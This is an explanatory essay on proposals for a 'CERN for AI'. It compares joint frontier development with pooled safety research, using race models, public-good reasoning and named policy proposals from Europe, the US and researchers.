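# International joint research institutions for AI: aims, variants and how to set one up

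## What an international joint research institution is

An international joint research institution is a body through which two or more states, or organisations acting for them, carry out research together towards a shared goal. The best-known example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Others are ITER (an experimental fusion reactor), the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. Since 2017, scientists, politicians and at least one head of a leading AI company have wished for something similar for artificial intelligence, usually under the name "CERN for AI". Some want states to build the most powerful AI systems together, so that no state feels it must hurry to build them alone. Others want states to pool the research that makes such systems safer, whoever builds them.

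An international joint research institution employs or funds scientists and produces findings of its own. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven kinds, one of which is joint research. The other six build scientific consensus; build political consensus and set norms; coordinate policy and regulation; enforce standards or restrictions; stabilise relations and respond to emergencies; or distribute benefits and access. These six mostly assess, regulate or share out technology that other people have made.

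The review defines an international joint research institution broadly, as one in which two or more states, or bodies that belong to them, work together on a shared problem or towards a common aim. The partners do not need a single site. Charlotte Stix, one of the writers in the review, proposed a European headquarters with a network of affiliated laboratories that would do most of the research. Companies and civil society can also be members, as in the AI Safety Project sketched in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

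### The technical terms

A modern AI model learns most of what it does through training, in which computers run the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its output. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model.

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. People in the field often measure it in chips or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. *CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the European Union, estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010.

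*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. It notes that chips are physical objects whose owner can stop others from using them, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to protect. States therefore have a good reason to share the cost of chips, and an equally good reason to worry about who might take the model weights.

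A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. This is a problem for an institution that may take years to set up, because it has to plan for frontier models that don't exist yet.

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does it safely. Safety research is work to understand, test for and reduce the harm a system may do, whether through misuse or through behaviour its makers did not intend. Ho and colleagues include evaluating dangerous characteristics, training methods that curb risky behaviour, and studying how to deploy a system safely. Safety and capabilities research are not always easy to separate, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful.

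A race, finally, is a contest in which each side takes less care or time because it fears the other will finish first. For example, two states might both want to test a new model for another six months before using it. If each suspects that the other will skip the tests, both skip them. This can happen even when neither government is reckless, and one government can't prevent it by slowing down alone.

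### Two aims, and sometimes a monopoly

Maas and Villalobos mainly distinguish joint research institutions by what each would speed up. They write that most would speed up the development of a technology, or the exploitation of a resource, to avoid races, while others would speed up the development of safety techniques.

A joint institution can be meant to speed up a technology in order to avoid a race. The idea is that states which own a result together lose much of their reason to get it before one another. Each gives up the lead it might have won alone in return for the assurance that no partner will surprise it with a finished system. The mechanism makes sense, though whether that assurance would hold in practice is a hard question.

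A joint safety laboratory, by contrast, tries to make the AI that companies and states build less dangerous while they continue to compete. In a table rating what international institutions might do against the problems they might solve, Ho and colleagues give joint development of frontier AI a "maybe" for managing geopolitical risk and safety research a "no". Both get a "maybe" for ensuring that AI is developed and used safely. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but they are a useful warning to a government that hopes to calm a rivalry by funding a safety institute.

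Some proposals also give the institution a monopoly, through an international rule that forbids anyone else to do the same research. Daniel Dewey suggested a joint project with sole rights to hazardous AI development, in the spirit of the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy. He conceded that this might be politically intractable.

These two aims do not cover every proposal. Many of the development proposals that Maas and Villalobos list have little to do with avoiding a race. LAION, a network that promotes open-source AI, asked the United States and its allies for a shared supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, overseen by democratically elected institutions. It wanted researchers outside the big companies to have machines to work on. Other governments and researchers want joint development so that they can catch up. This aim is close to the opposite of avoiding a race,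 and it explains much of the confusion around the most popular name for these bodies.

### How the phrase "CERN for AI" spread

The first public proposal for such an institution seems to have come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former Uber researcher, at a United Nations summit in Geneva in June 2017. MIT Technology Review's *How Can We Optimize AI for the Greatest Good, Instead of Profit?* (2017) reported the idea at the time, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) also credits Marcus with suggesting it first. He explained it at more length that July in a *New York Times* article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the big problems and that corporate ones spent their effort on things like placing advertisements. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. The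 project was entirely about improving AI's capabilities, because he thought AI did not work well enough. Marcus later recalled that the proposal met with "relatively little response".

The idea gained more support in Europe. In January 2018, Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence published an article on the OECD's forum asking whether the world needed a "CERN for AI". Slusallek's slide deck on the same theme, *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, described the mission as a collaborative effort to accelerate the development and uptake of AI for the benefit of all, on an open platform with close links to industry. The European version was to cost €100 million a year for ten years. *A European Vision for AI*, which Slusallek wrote with Hoos and Irgens, called for a confederation of European AI laboratories named CLAIRE, which adopted "CERN for AI"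 as a slogan.

CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a dated list of writings on the idea, has no entries for 2021 or 2022, then eight for June 2023 alone, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. One is a *Politico* article about the AI ambitions of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Another is a letter to the *Financial Times* dismissing talk of a CERN for AI as rhetoric.

As the phrase drew new attention, people also began using it for an institution devoted to AI safety. Marcus, who started the phrase, wrote in October 2023 that he had been thinking in 2017 about AI for medicine rather than safety, and that he now favoured a CERN for AI safety. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also discussed a CERN for AI as a body for coordinating international safety research, and reported that some supporters thought it should not build AI systems of its own.

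Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, by contrast, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, and presented it as a way for Europe to lead in AI innovation. Juijn and colleagues developed the idea into a plan for a European developer of frontier models. Its core mission would be trustworthy AI, but they also want it because Europe lags far behind American companies. Their budget of €30–35 billion over three years comes to roughly a hundred times Slusallek's yearly figure, though the two projects share a name.

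At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen said Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success with "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. A reporter asked the Commission whether Switzerland, where CERN is based, could take part. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a spokeswoman answered that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

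Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, invoked CERN as a way to slow everyone down, whereas von der Leyen invokes it to make Europe faster. In remarks that appear in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he said that the best scientists would ideally collaborate in a "CERN-like effort" on the last stages of work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They would understand each step before taking the next, even if this took a decade or two longer.

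Hassabis described this as an option that was not pursued. *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he has since stepped down as chief executive and now advocates a different kind of institution, an independent, industry-funded body that would test frontier models before release. He compares its eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog. In Maas and Villalobos's terms, this proposal falls under the enforcement of standards, and competing companies would still develop the frontier models.

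A few people try to combine the two aims. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines a CERN for AI as one civilian development effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies so that the technology is secure, safe and in the global interest. On this view, joint development is itself the safety measure. The position is coherent, but it requires much more of states than a safety laboratory does, since they would have to hand over the work they compete in. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts that go by the name and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. A government that supports a "CERN for AI" could therefore have any of several different institutions in mind.

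### Four versions of the same laboratory

Sastry and colleagues list four possible technical objectives for a CERN for AI, without recommending any of them. It could serve as a general computing facility, develop frontier models, work on AI for public goods, or do safety research. If six states jointly bought a cluster of 20,000 AI chips, for example, they could use it for any of these purposes.

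If the members run it as a computing facility, a committee allocates chip time to research groups that apply for it. One group might study proteins, another might try to make chatbots reason better, and a third might look for ways to stop chatbots from lying. The balance between capabilities and safety research depends only on which applications the committee approves. This is probably the easiest version to agree on, because it lets each member believe it is paying for what it wants. It is also the version most likely to advance capabilities without anyone having decided to.

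If the six states want a frontier developer, most of the chips go to a single training run, perhaps for months. Many people would like to steal the resulting weights, so they need protection, and the members must decide who may use the model and on what terms. Sastry and colleagues imagine such a developer training frontier models safely and for broadly shared benefit. Of the four versions, this is the one that could replace a race to build frontier models, if those racing agree to join.

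A centre for public goods would use the same chips for clean energy, medical research or development goals. It is somewhat separate from the dispute over aims, because a model that finds tumours on scans may be valuable but does not end a contest over frontier systems or make those systems safer.

In a safety laboratory, researchers would run experiments on AI models to learn why they behave as they do and how to control them. The laboratory would need frontier models as well as chips. It would have to get the models from the companies that own them, unless it trained its own and so became a frontier developer too. Chatham House expects a safety body to depend on commercial laboratories for this reason.

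### The order of the decisions

A founder has to choose the institution's aim first, because most of the other decisions depend on it. The aim can be to develop AI jointly or to pool safety research, and a founder who chooses safety research has to check that it does not mostly make AI more capable. The next decision is whom to include as members. An institution meant to end a race has to include the states that are racing, while a safety laboratory can start with whoever is willing. The founder can then decide whether to forbid the same work elsewhere, which depends on who has joined because a treaty ban does not bind states that refuse to sign it.

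The founders then agree on the legal form, voting rules and funding shares, and after that look for computing power, money and researchers. They settle access to models and the rules on publishing last, but a founder who wants a safety laboratory should start asking companies about access much earlier, because otherwise the laboratory may open with a full staff and no frontier model to study.

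## Deciding whether to develop the technology jointly

Joint development might end a race between states, because those that own an AI project together have little to gain from finishing before the others. A disaster would still harm all of them, so self-interest should make them prefer careful work.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two blocs are trying to build the same powerful AI system. Careful work carries a 5% chance of disaster and fast work a 20% chance. The winner gets a payoff of 100 and the loser gets 20, but both get 0 if there is a disaster. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one works fast, it wins, and everyone faces the 20% chance of disaster.

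If both blocs are careful, each has a 95% chance of receiving a payoff that averages 60 (halfway between 100 and 20), so its expected payoff is 57. If both are fast, the chance falls to 80% and the expected payoff to 48. If only one is fast, the chance is also 80%, so the fast bloc can expect 80 (80% of 100) and the careful one 16 (80% of 20).

| What one bloc can expect | Rival works carefully | Rival works fast |
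|---|---|---|
| It works carefully | 57 | 16 |
| It works fast | 80 | 48 |

Each bloc does better by working fast, whether the other is careful (80 against 57) or fast (48 against 16). Both therefore work fast and get 48 each, although they would get 57 each if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help much, because each side would gain by breaking it.

If the two blocs merge their projects and split the gain, the prizes still add up to 120, so each bloc gets 60 unless something goes wrong. Careful work is worth 57 to each and fast work 48. They no longer have a rival to beat, so they choose careful work.

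The same problem returns as soon as one capable outsider starts its own project. As a single contestant, the merged project faces the same payoff table as before. Working fast gives it 80 rather than 57 if the outsider does not work fast, and 48 rather than 16 if the outsider does. The outsider has the same incentive, so both work fast, and the merged project's two members must divide its 48 between them.

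If the loser gets 70 instead of 20, perhaps because the winner has guaranteed it access to the technology, mutual care is worth 80.75 to each bloc and breaking ranks is worth 80, so the blocs can stay careful without merging, though only by a small margin. If the loser still gets 20 but fast work carries a 50% chance of disaster, breaking ranks brings 50, less than the 57 from mutual care. But a bloc that expects its rival to be fast still does better by being fast too (30 rather than 10), so the race could start merely because one bloc suspects the other of being fast.

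### What the formal models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general version, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

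Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and that win is now riskier. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

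With µ and *e* both set to 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of disaster for five teams, 75% for four, 67% for three and 50% for two. A single team has no competitors, so it takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Going from five teams to two therefore removes 30 percentage points of risk, and merging the last two removes the other 50. These percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that a joint project could miss most of the benefit if it leaves out one serious competitor.

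Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number, and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. However, they found that more teams can mean less danger when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 5 and *e* (enmity) at 0.5, their formulas give about a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

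They also found that disaster is more likely when everyone knows everyone's capability. With two teams and the same settings of 1, the chance rises from 50% to 67%. This would be awkward for a joint institution, where scientists from rival states learn a good deal about one another's work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied the role of information further in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

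However, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome they find among strategies based on the current position. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risk only holding back is stable. Restraint is easier to keep up when the firms can see each other's progress, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

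Fudenberg and Koh had profit-seeking firms in mind, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. If they do, an institution could achieve the most with the least effort in the middle range, because each side there will already hold back once it expects the other to.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which contestants deploy early, even when the risks outweigh the expected gain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning while they wait, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* whoever comes second gets little. Whether fear of disaster slows a race therefore seems to depend a great deal on how much the loser keeps.

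Some philosophers doubt that winning the race is worth so much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each side 5 points if neither races, and 3 to a side that races alone and wins. A government that accepted those values wouldn't want to race alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons for pessimism about racing: a rival may get there first, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. I find it hard to see how a joint project could begin without some of this pessimism, since a government that is sure it can win safely has little reason to share.

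### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

Rivals may be able to avoid a race without merging. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a leader and a laggard who are both working towards a "transformative" AI that would give its owner a lasting advantage. Along the way they make ordinary discoveries, which are useful in themselves but sometimes cause accidents that hurt both. Under the deal the paper studies, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends for good and the race resumes.

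The leader gets a clear path to the transformative system, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new things. Whether they accept depends on the gap *G*, counted in discoveries, and on α, the benefit that each ordinary discovery brings per period. Stafford and Trager prove the first of these results and support the second partly by computation:

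- There is a threshold α* such that, if and only if α is no higher than α*, a large enough gap makes it possible for the laggard to stay out of research for good. It may do so because of a deal, or because it has given up.
- If α is in a middle range above α*, a deal can hold only when *G* lies between a lower limit *G*′ and an upper limit *G*″. At any other gap, both sides race until one wins. This requires that discoveries come often enough, that any one discovery is unlikely enough to be the decisive one, and that the stakes of winning or losing are high enough.

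If α is higher still, no gap prevents a race.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal to share holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is only one, the laggard thinks it can overtake and breaks the deal. If the gap is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. High stakes help the deal hold because they make the leader more afraid of a race it might lose. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, with everything else unchanged, the leader won't share at any gap.

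Sharing technology with a laggard can work where paying it to stay out fails. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In some settings, a sharing deal holds even when the leader can't check whether the laggard is doing research in secret.

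Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons. Several countries close to building a bomb objected, and the superpowers added the promise of civilian help. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. But historians disagree about whether the treaty was a trade of this kind, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

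The nuclear comparison also makes the useful and dangerous sides of AI look easier to separate than they are. A power station and a bomb are different objects, even if they draw on the same knowledge, but the same discovery may make a general-purpose model both more useful and more dangerous. Stafford and Trager don't say how to measure a "unit" of research, and a real agreement would have to settle that first. Still, the leader would have to give up much less under their deal than in a merger, and a joint institution could pass the discoveries on.

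### Merging leaders and pooling followers

"Joint development" can mean either a merger of those already leading in AI or a pooling of resources by states too small to compete alone. The argument that joint development ends a race applies only to a merger of leaders, because that reduces the number of competitors, whereas pooling by smaller states may add one.

A full merger would need the United States and China in the same project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership. The partnership would gradually take in private developers until it conducted most of the largest training runs, which might reduce the number of projects from about four to one. According to the paper, the partnership's clear lead over every rival would weaken the incentive to cut corners, but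 power would be more concentrated and the project would be more bureaucratic than the market.

The claim about a clear lead has some formal support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the top team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to full safety. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. But the second team in the model can only race. A real state that sees a hostile alliance getting further ahead has other options, and Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a shift in the balance of power could make states quick to act in a crisis. An allied merger might therefore make engineers more careful but also make other states more afraid.

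*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a race in which any two participants may agree to work together and share compute. Even two participants must settle who owns the results and how each will check on the other, without revealing commercial secrets before they sign. Founders should also consider whether members will keep running their own frontier projects. If they do, each still has a private lead to protect, and they will go on racing inside the institution.

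### The case for pooling followers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for countries behind the leaders to pool their efforts. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the proposals of Ho and colleagues, and Holger Hoos, one of the people behind CLAIRE. It is written for "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing power but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone.

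In their view, such countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If a country relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy its sensitive data, cut off or degrade the service, keep the best models for itself, or demand worse terms of trade. The models would also reflect the supplier's values. But if a country avoids foreign AI for these reasons, it falls behind other states in productivity, science and military power.

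Abecassis and colleagues compare four possible solutions. A company keeps a closed model on its own machines and rents out access to it, while anyone can download the weights of an open model.

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly: some months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Yes at first, with lasting dependency |
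| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Support national champions | Partly: behind the frontier, with scattered efforts | Partly | No: each country pays for the same infrastructure |
| Form a multinational partnership | Yes, with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes, with guaranteed access | Yes, with shared costs |

The partnership comes out best in every column, which should make readers a little suspicious. The other three strategies already exist, so their faults are visible, while the partnership is still a plan. Abecassis and colleagues took the table from an earlier proposal and added the partnership to it. They also admit that the project would need advanced chips, and American companies supply many of these, so the "yes" under sovereignty should be a "partly" as well.

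Open models are the hardest alternative to dismiss, because they are cheap and nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues accept that open models may be good enough for many commercial uses, and that some are only about three months behind the most advanced models in certain capabilities. Their objection is mostly about the future. Licences can forbid military use, and security agencies may stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. The leading companies will also earn the money to extend their lead, and if AI begins to speed up AI research, a gap of a few months could become very large. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on a prediction that others will adopt policies that end the release of advanced open models.

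Others think the wish for sovereignty is itself a mistake. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that one critic, Leicht, considers it a miscalibrated reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". A country may spend heavily on its own model and still depend on foreign ones if nobody prefers what it built.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave its members with trained people, good datasets and computing infrastructure. That is true, but they also write that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the dangers of dependency and weakness. A government should therefore decide early whether it would still want the project if the partnership came third.

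### Whether a new contender calms the race

One argument against a pool of followers is that it would make the race worse by adding another team. In Armstrong and colleagues' basic formula, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The newcomer would also start from behind, so it would have the most reason to skip tests. If it did well enough to threaten the leader, the leader would lose the margin that allowed it to be careful.

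The best reply is that a third contender could lower the stakes. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with powerful technology might make falling behind less serious for a state, and might keep the competing powers from concentrating so much power. In the worked example, this would be like raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 70. A pool might also have more bargaining power. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader refuses to share with a laggard three discoveries behind but will share with one that is two behind, so a pool that closed part of the gap might turn a refusal into a deal. However, their model has only two players and doesn't cover how a third would change the bargain.

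Abecassis and colleagues add that a responsible project would start a "race to the top", in which other developers improved their conduct to compete for scarce researchers. This is possible but seems the weakest of the arguments, since it depends on many researchers caring more about an employer's conduct than about the pay and the chips it offers.

A pool of followers probably has little effect on the race while it stays well behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader responds only to the team in second place, so a distant third changes nothing. As the pool gets close to the leader, it gains bargaining power but also makes the race riskier. How it behaves then matters more than its size. A pool that is ready to slow down in return for access and safety commitments could ease the race, but one that has promised its voters first place would find it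 very hard to make that trade.

### What European leaders say they want

European leaders have mostly talked about catching up. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. Mobile World Live reported that she wanted European scientists and companies to develop "the most advanced very large models". President Emmanuel Macron presented a separate €109 billion investment plan as France's equivalent of Stargate, the American data-centre project involving OpenAI.

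By the end of 2026, talk of a race had become explicit. On 2 December, Macron met other European leaders and eight large companies at the Élysée Palace in Paris. "We can win this race and we want to win this race," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Von der Leyen gave a reason close to the one in the *Blueprint*, saying that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where the risk of dependency was greatest.

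American politicians use the same vocabulary. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which suggests that politicians' talk of a race can start one before all the competitors are racing.

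Macron may have meant something less dramatic. Most of the projects that Boursorama (2026) lists from the December meeting concern industry, such as chips for cars and robots, low-emission aircraft and vehicle testing. Only one, a plan by the French developer Mistral AI and the Dutch machine maker ASML to build computing capacity, is directly about leading AI models. The race models don't describe contests to sell better aircraft. But none of these statements includes an offer to slow down if others do. A founder who wants European money for a project to end the race should expect its funders to have a different goal.

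### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and then distribute it. It wouldn't need to win a race to develop AI, because it could buy access from existing developers. They modeled it partly on Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank.

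One reason for such a body is that commercial models may serve many countries badly. They may work poorly in local languages, cost too much, or be too restricted for local developers to adapt. The Collaborative could pool money to fill those gaps. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much, because people also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. They are unsure whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of development aid.

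The other reason, which they call more speculative, is political. States might accept stricter rules, or limits on military AI, in return for membership and access to safe technology. This resembles Stafford and Trager's bargain, except that an institution takes the leader's place. The Collaborative's experts could also use its models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and to study dangers before similar systems became common elsewhere.

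But the Collaborative would have to share the technology it is trying to control. Advanced AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that finds security flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers. If the Collaborative shares only weak models, membership will be little reward and will reassure nobody. Sharing strong models would make each new member another place from which the weights could leak.

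Ho and colleagues suggest a clear mandate, tight security around the model weights, and the exclusion of states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. The exclusions would make the Collaborative safer, but the excluded states are also the most likely to feel they must build their own. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a workable balance exists. A founder would have to answer that question for each model, since a system that is safe to share one year may help build a much more dangerous one the next.

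## Deciding whether to pool safety research instead

Founders who find joint development too dangerous or too hard to negotiate can pool safety research instead. The members don't have to agree on who will own a powerful AI system, because they aren't building one. They can also give away most of their results, since each member is safer if its rivals use those results.

### Why everyone pays too little

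Published safety research fits the economic definition of a public good well, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to stop others from using it. If a laboratory in Toronto publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, developers in Seoul and Beijing can use the method as soon as they read about it, and the laboratory loses nothing.

To see why such research gets too little money, suppose ten states are considering three projects that cost 30 each (these numbers are also invented). The first project would bring every state a benefit worth 40, the second 10 and the third 2. A single state would pay for the first project if it had to, because 40 is more than 30. No single state would pay for the second, since it would spend 30 to gain 10, although the ten states together would gain 100. The third isn't worth doing, because its total benefit is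 only 20. If the states don't cooperate, they pay for only the first project when they should pay for the first two. If they split the cost of the second, each pays 3 and gains 10.

A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and to people who aren't its customers. Ho and colleagues conclude that AI safety may be underfunded by default, and that states could correct this by contributing to a common project. Chatham House's examples of what the private sector might undersupply include tests of model robustness, tools for auditors, and datasets for finding harmful biases.

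Splitting the cost gives each state a new reason to stay out of the second project, since it would still get its 10 and save its 3. But the other nine can carry on without it, and so could a group of only four, who would pay 7.5 each and gain 10. This is a large advantage over joint development, where a capable state that refuses to join may restart the race. A state that uses safety research without paying for it annoys the others but still makes everyone a little safer.

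The public-good argument doesn't cover all safety research. Developers have good commercial reasons to stop chatbots from inventing court cases, for example, because few lawyers want a product that does this. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, gives the example of American car insurers, which paid for crash tests because safer cars meant fewer claims. Public money matters most for research that nobody can sell, such as work on rare disasters or tests that might show a product is too dangerous to release.

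### A laboratory for safety research

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose would do safety research on the scale of CERN or ITER. It would have substantial computing power, its own engineers, and agreements giving it access to AI companies' models. Experts in AI, safety and other relevant fields would work together on problems such as monitoring systems in use and responding to accidents. Ho and colleagues hope that the project's prestige and equipment would also attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

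Ho and colleagues expect the actors most worried about AI to start the project, such as the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups, because countries disagree about how dangerous AI is. Companies and charities would take part because they employ many of the people who know most about AI safety. In the long run, Ho and colleagues want a broad membership so that developers around the world recognise the research and use it.

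The project would publish any results that matter for safety, so that anyone could use them. Its members could jointly own any commercially valuable results or license them cheaply, as CERN does with some of its inventions. For example, if the project found that a popular training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, it would publish the finding, but if it also developed software that halves the cost of running experiments, only members would get cheap access. These commercial benefits would give states a selfish reason to join.

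The rule is sensible but will be hard to apply to some of the most useful results. For example, many companies would pay for a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. If the members decide such cases themselves, they will be tempted to call too many results commercial. I think the project would need an independent panel to decide, with publication as the default.

Ho and colleagues are unsure whether a joint safety research project is a good idea. It might take safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and it might have trouble getting access to the best models.

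### Whether one country could do the work alone

A rich country could pay for safety research by itself and publish the results. Frazier, an American law professor, thinks this would work badly. He wants a cycle in which researchers discover the risks of a technology, which he calls "risk research", lawmakers respond to what they find, and the new laws fund more research. Risk research needs money, expertise and independence, and he argues that an international body would have more of all three.

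He compares the billions that Meta alone planned to spend on computing power with the $140 million that the US National Science Foundation had to divide among six AI research projects, only some of which concerned risk. He also points out that no country has a monopoly on AI talent, and that researchers may be unwilling or legally unable to work for a foreign government.

Frazier's more interesting argument is that national research programmes have limited independence, because they usually have to serve national goals as well. An official task force designed a shared computing facility for American researchers, the National AI Research Resource, and its final report mentioned the importance of "American dominance" in AI. Frazier expects Congress to want progress towards that goal in return for its money, even if researchers then spend less time on risks. A similar facility proposed for California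 would have accepted private donations, which could come with conditions.

He also points to physics, where in 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, an enormous particle accelerator, while CERN was working on a similar machine at nearly one-eighth of the cost. Even the world's richest country was unwilling to keep paying for big science alone when a cheaper international option existed.

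These arguments are good, but the one about independence applies to international bodies too. Each member government has its own interests and might try to stop a study that would embarrass one of its companies. An international body is independent of each member only if no member can block its work or ruin it by withdrawing.

Frazier himself doubts that a CERN for AI could succeed. CERN's founders were European neighbours with a shared history, and they wanted to do pure science with no military purpose. States today see AI as a source of both wealth and military power, so they are unlikely to pool as much. He thinks a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which periodically assesses existing research, would be more realistic. It would certainly be cheaper, but such a panel can only assess experiments that somebody has already paid for, so it wouldn't solve underfunding.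 Frazier's argument for pooling money and researchers therefore supports something closer to the Safety Project than to the panel he prefers.

### The network of government institutes

The main international body in this field is a network rather than an institution. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not one of its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

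An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and does or funds safety research. An international network connects these institutes, which do the work with their own staff. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) argues for the network on economic grounds, because institutes that divide the work can avoid repeating one another's research, though cooperation also takes staff time and perhaps money. The network has had little money to distribute. At its launch, governments and foundations promised a little over $11 million for research on AI-generated content, a small sum by the standards of AI and not a budget for the network itself.

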